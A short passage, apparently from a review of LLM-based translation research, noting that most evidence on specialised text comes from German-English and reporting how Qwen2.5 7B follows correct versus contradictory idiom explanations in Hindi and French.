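Much of the evidence on specialised text also comes from one language pair, German and English. Tan and colleagues and Li and colleagues used only this pair, as did most of the other experiments on the multi-domain benchmark. Large models handle both languages well. In languages they handle less well, examples tend to help more, but wrong information in the prompt may do more harm. In Sun and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5 7B adopted correct explanations for 85% of Hindi idioms and 67% of French ones. When the explanation had the opposite meaning, the model's fidelity fell to 0.3 for Hindi and 0.7 for French.
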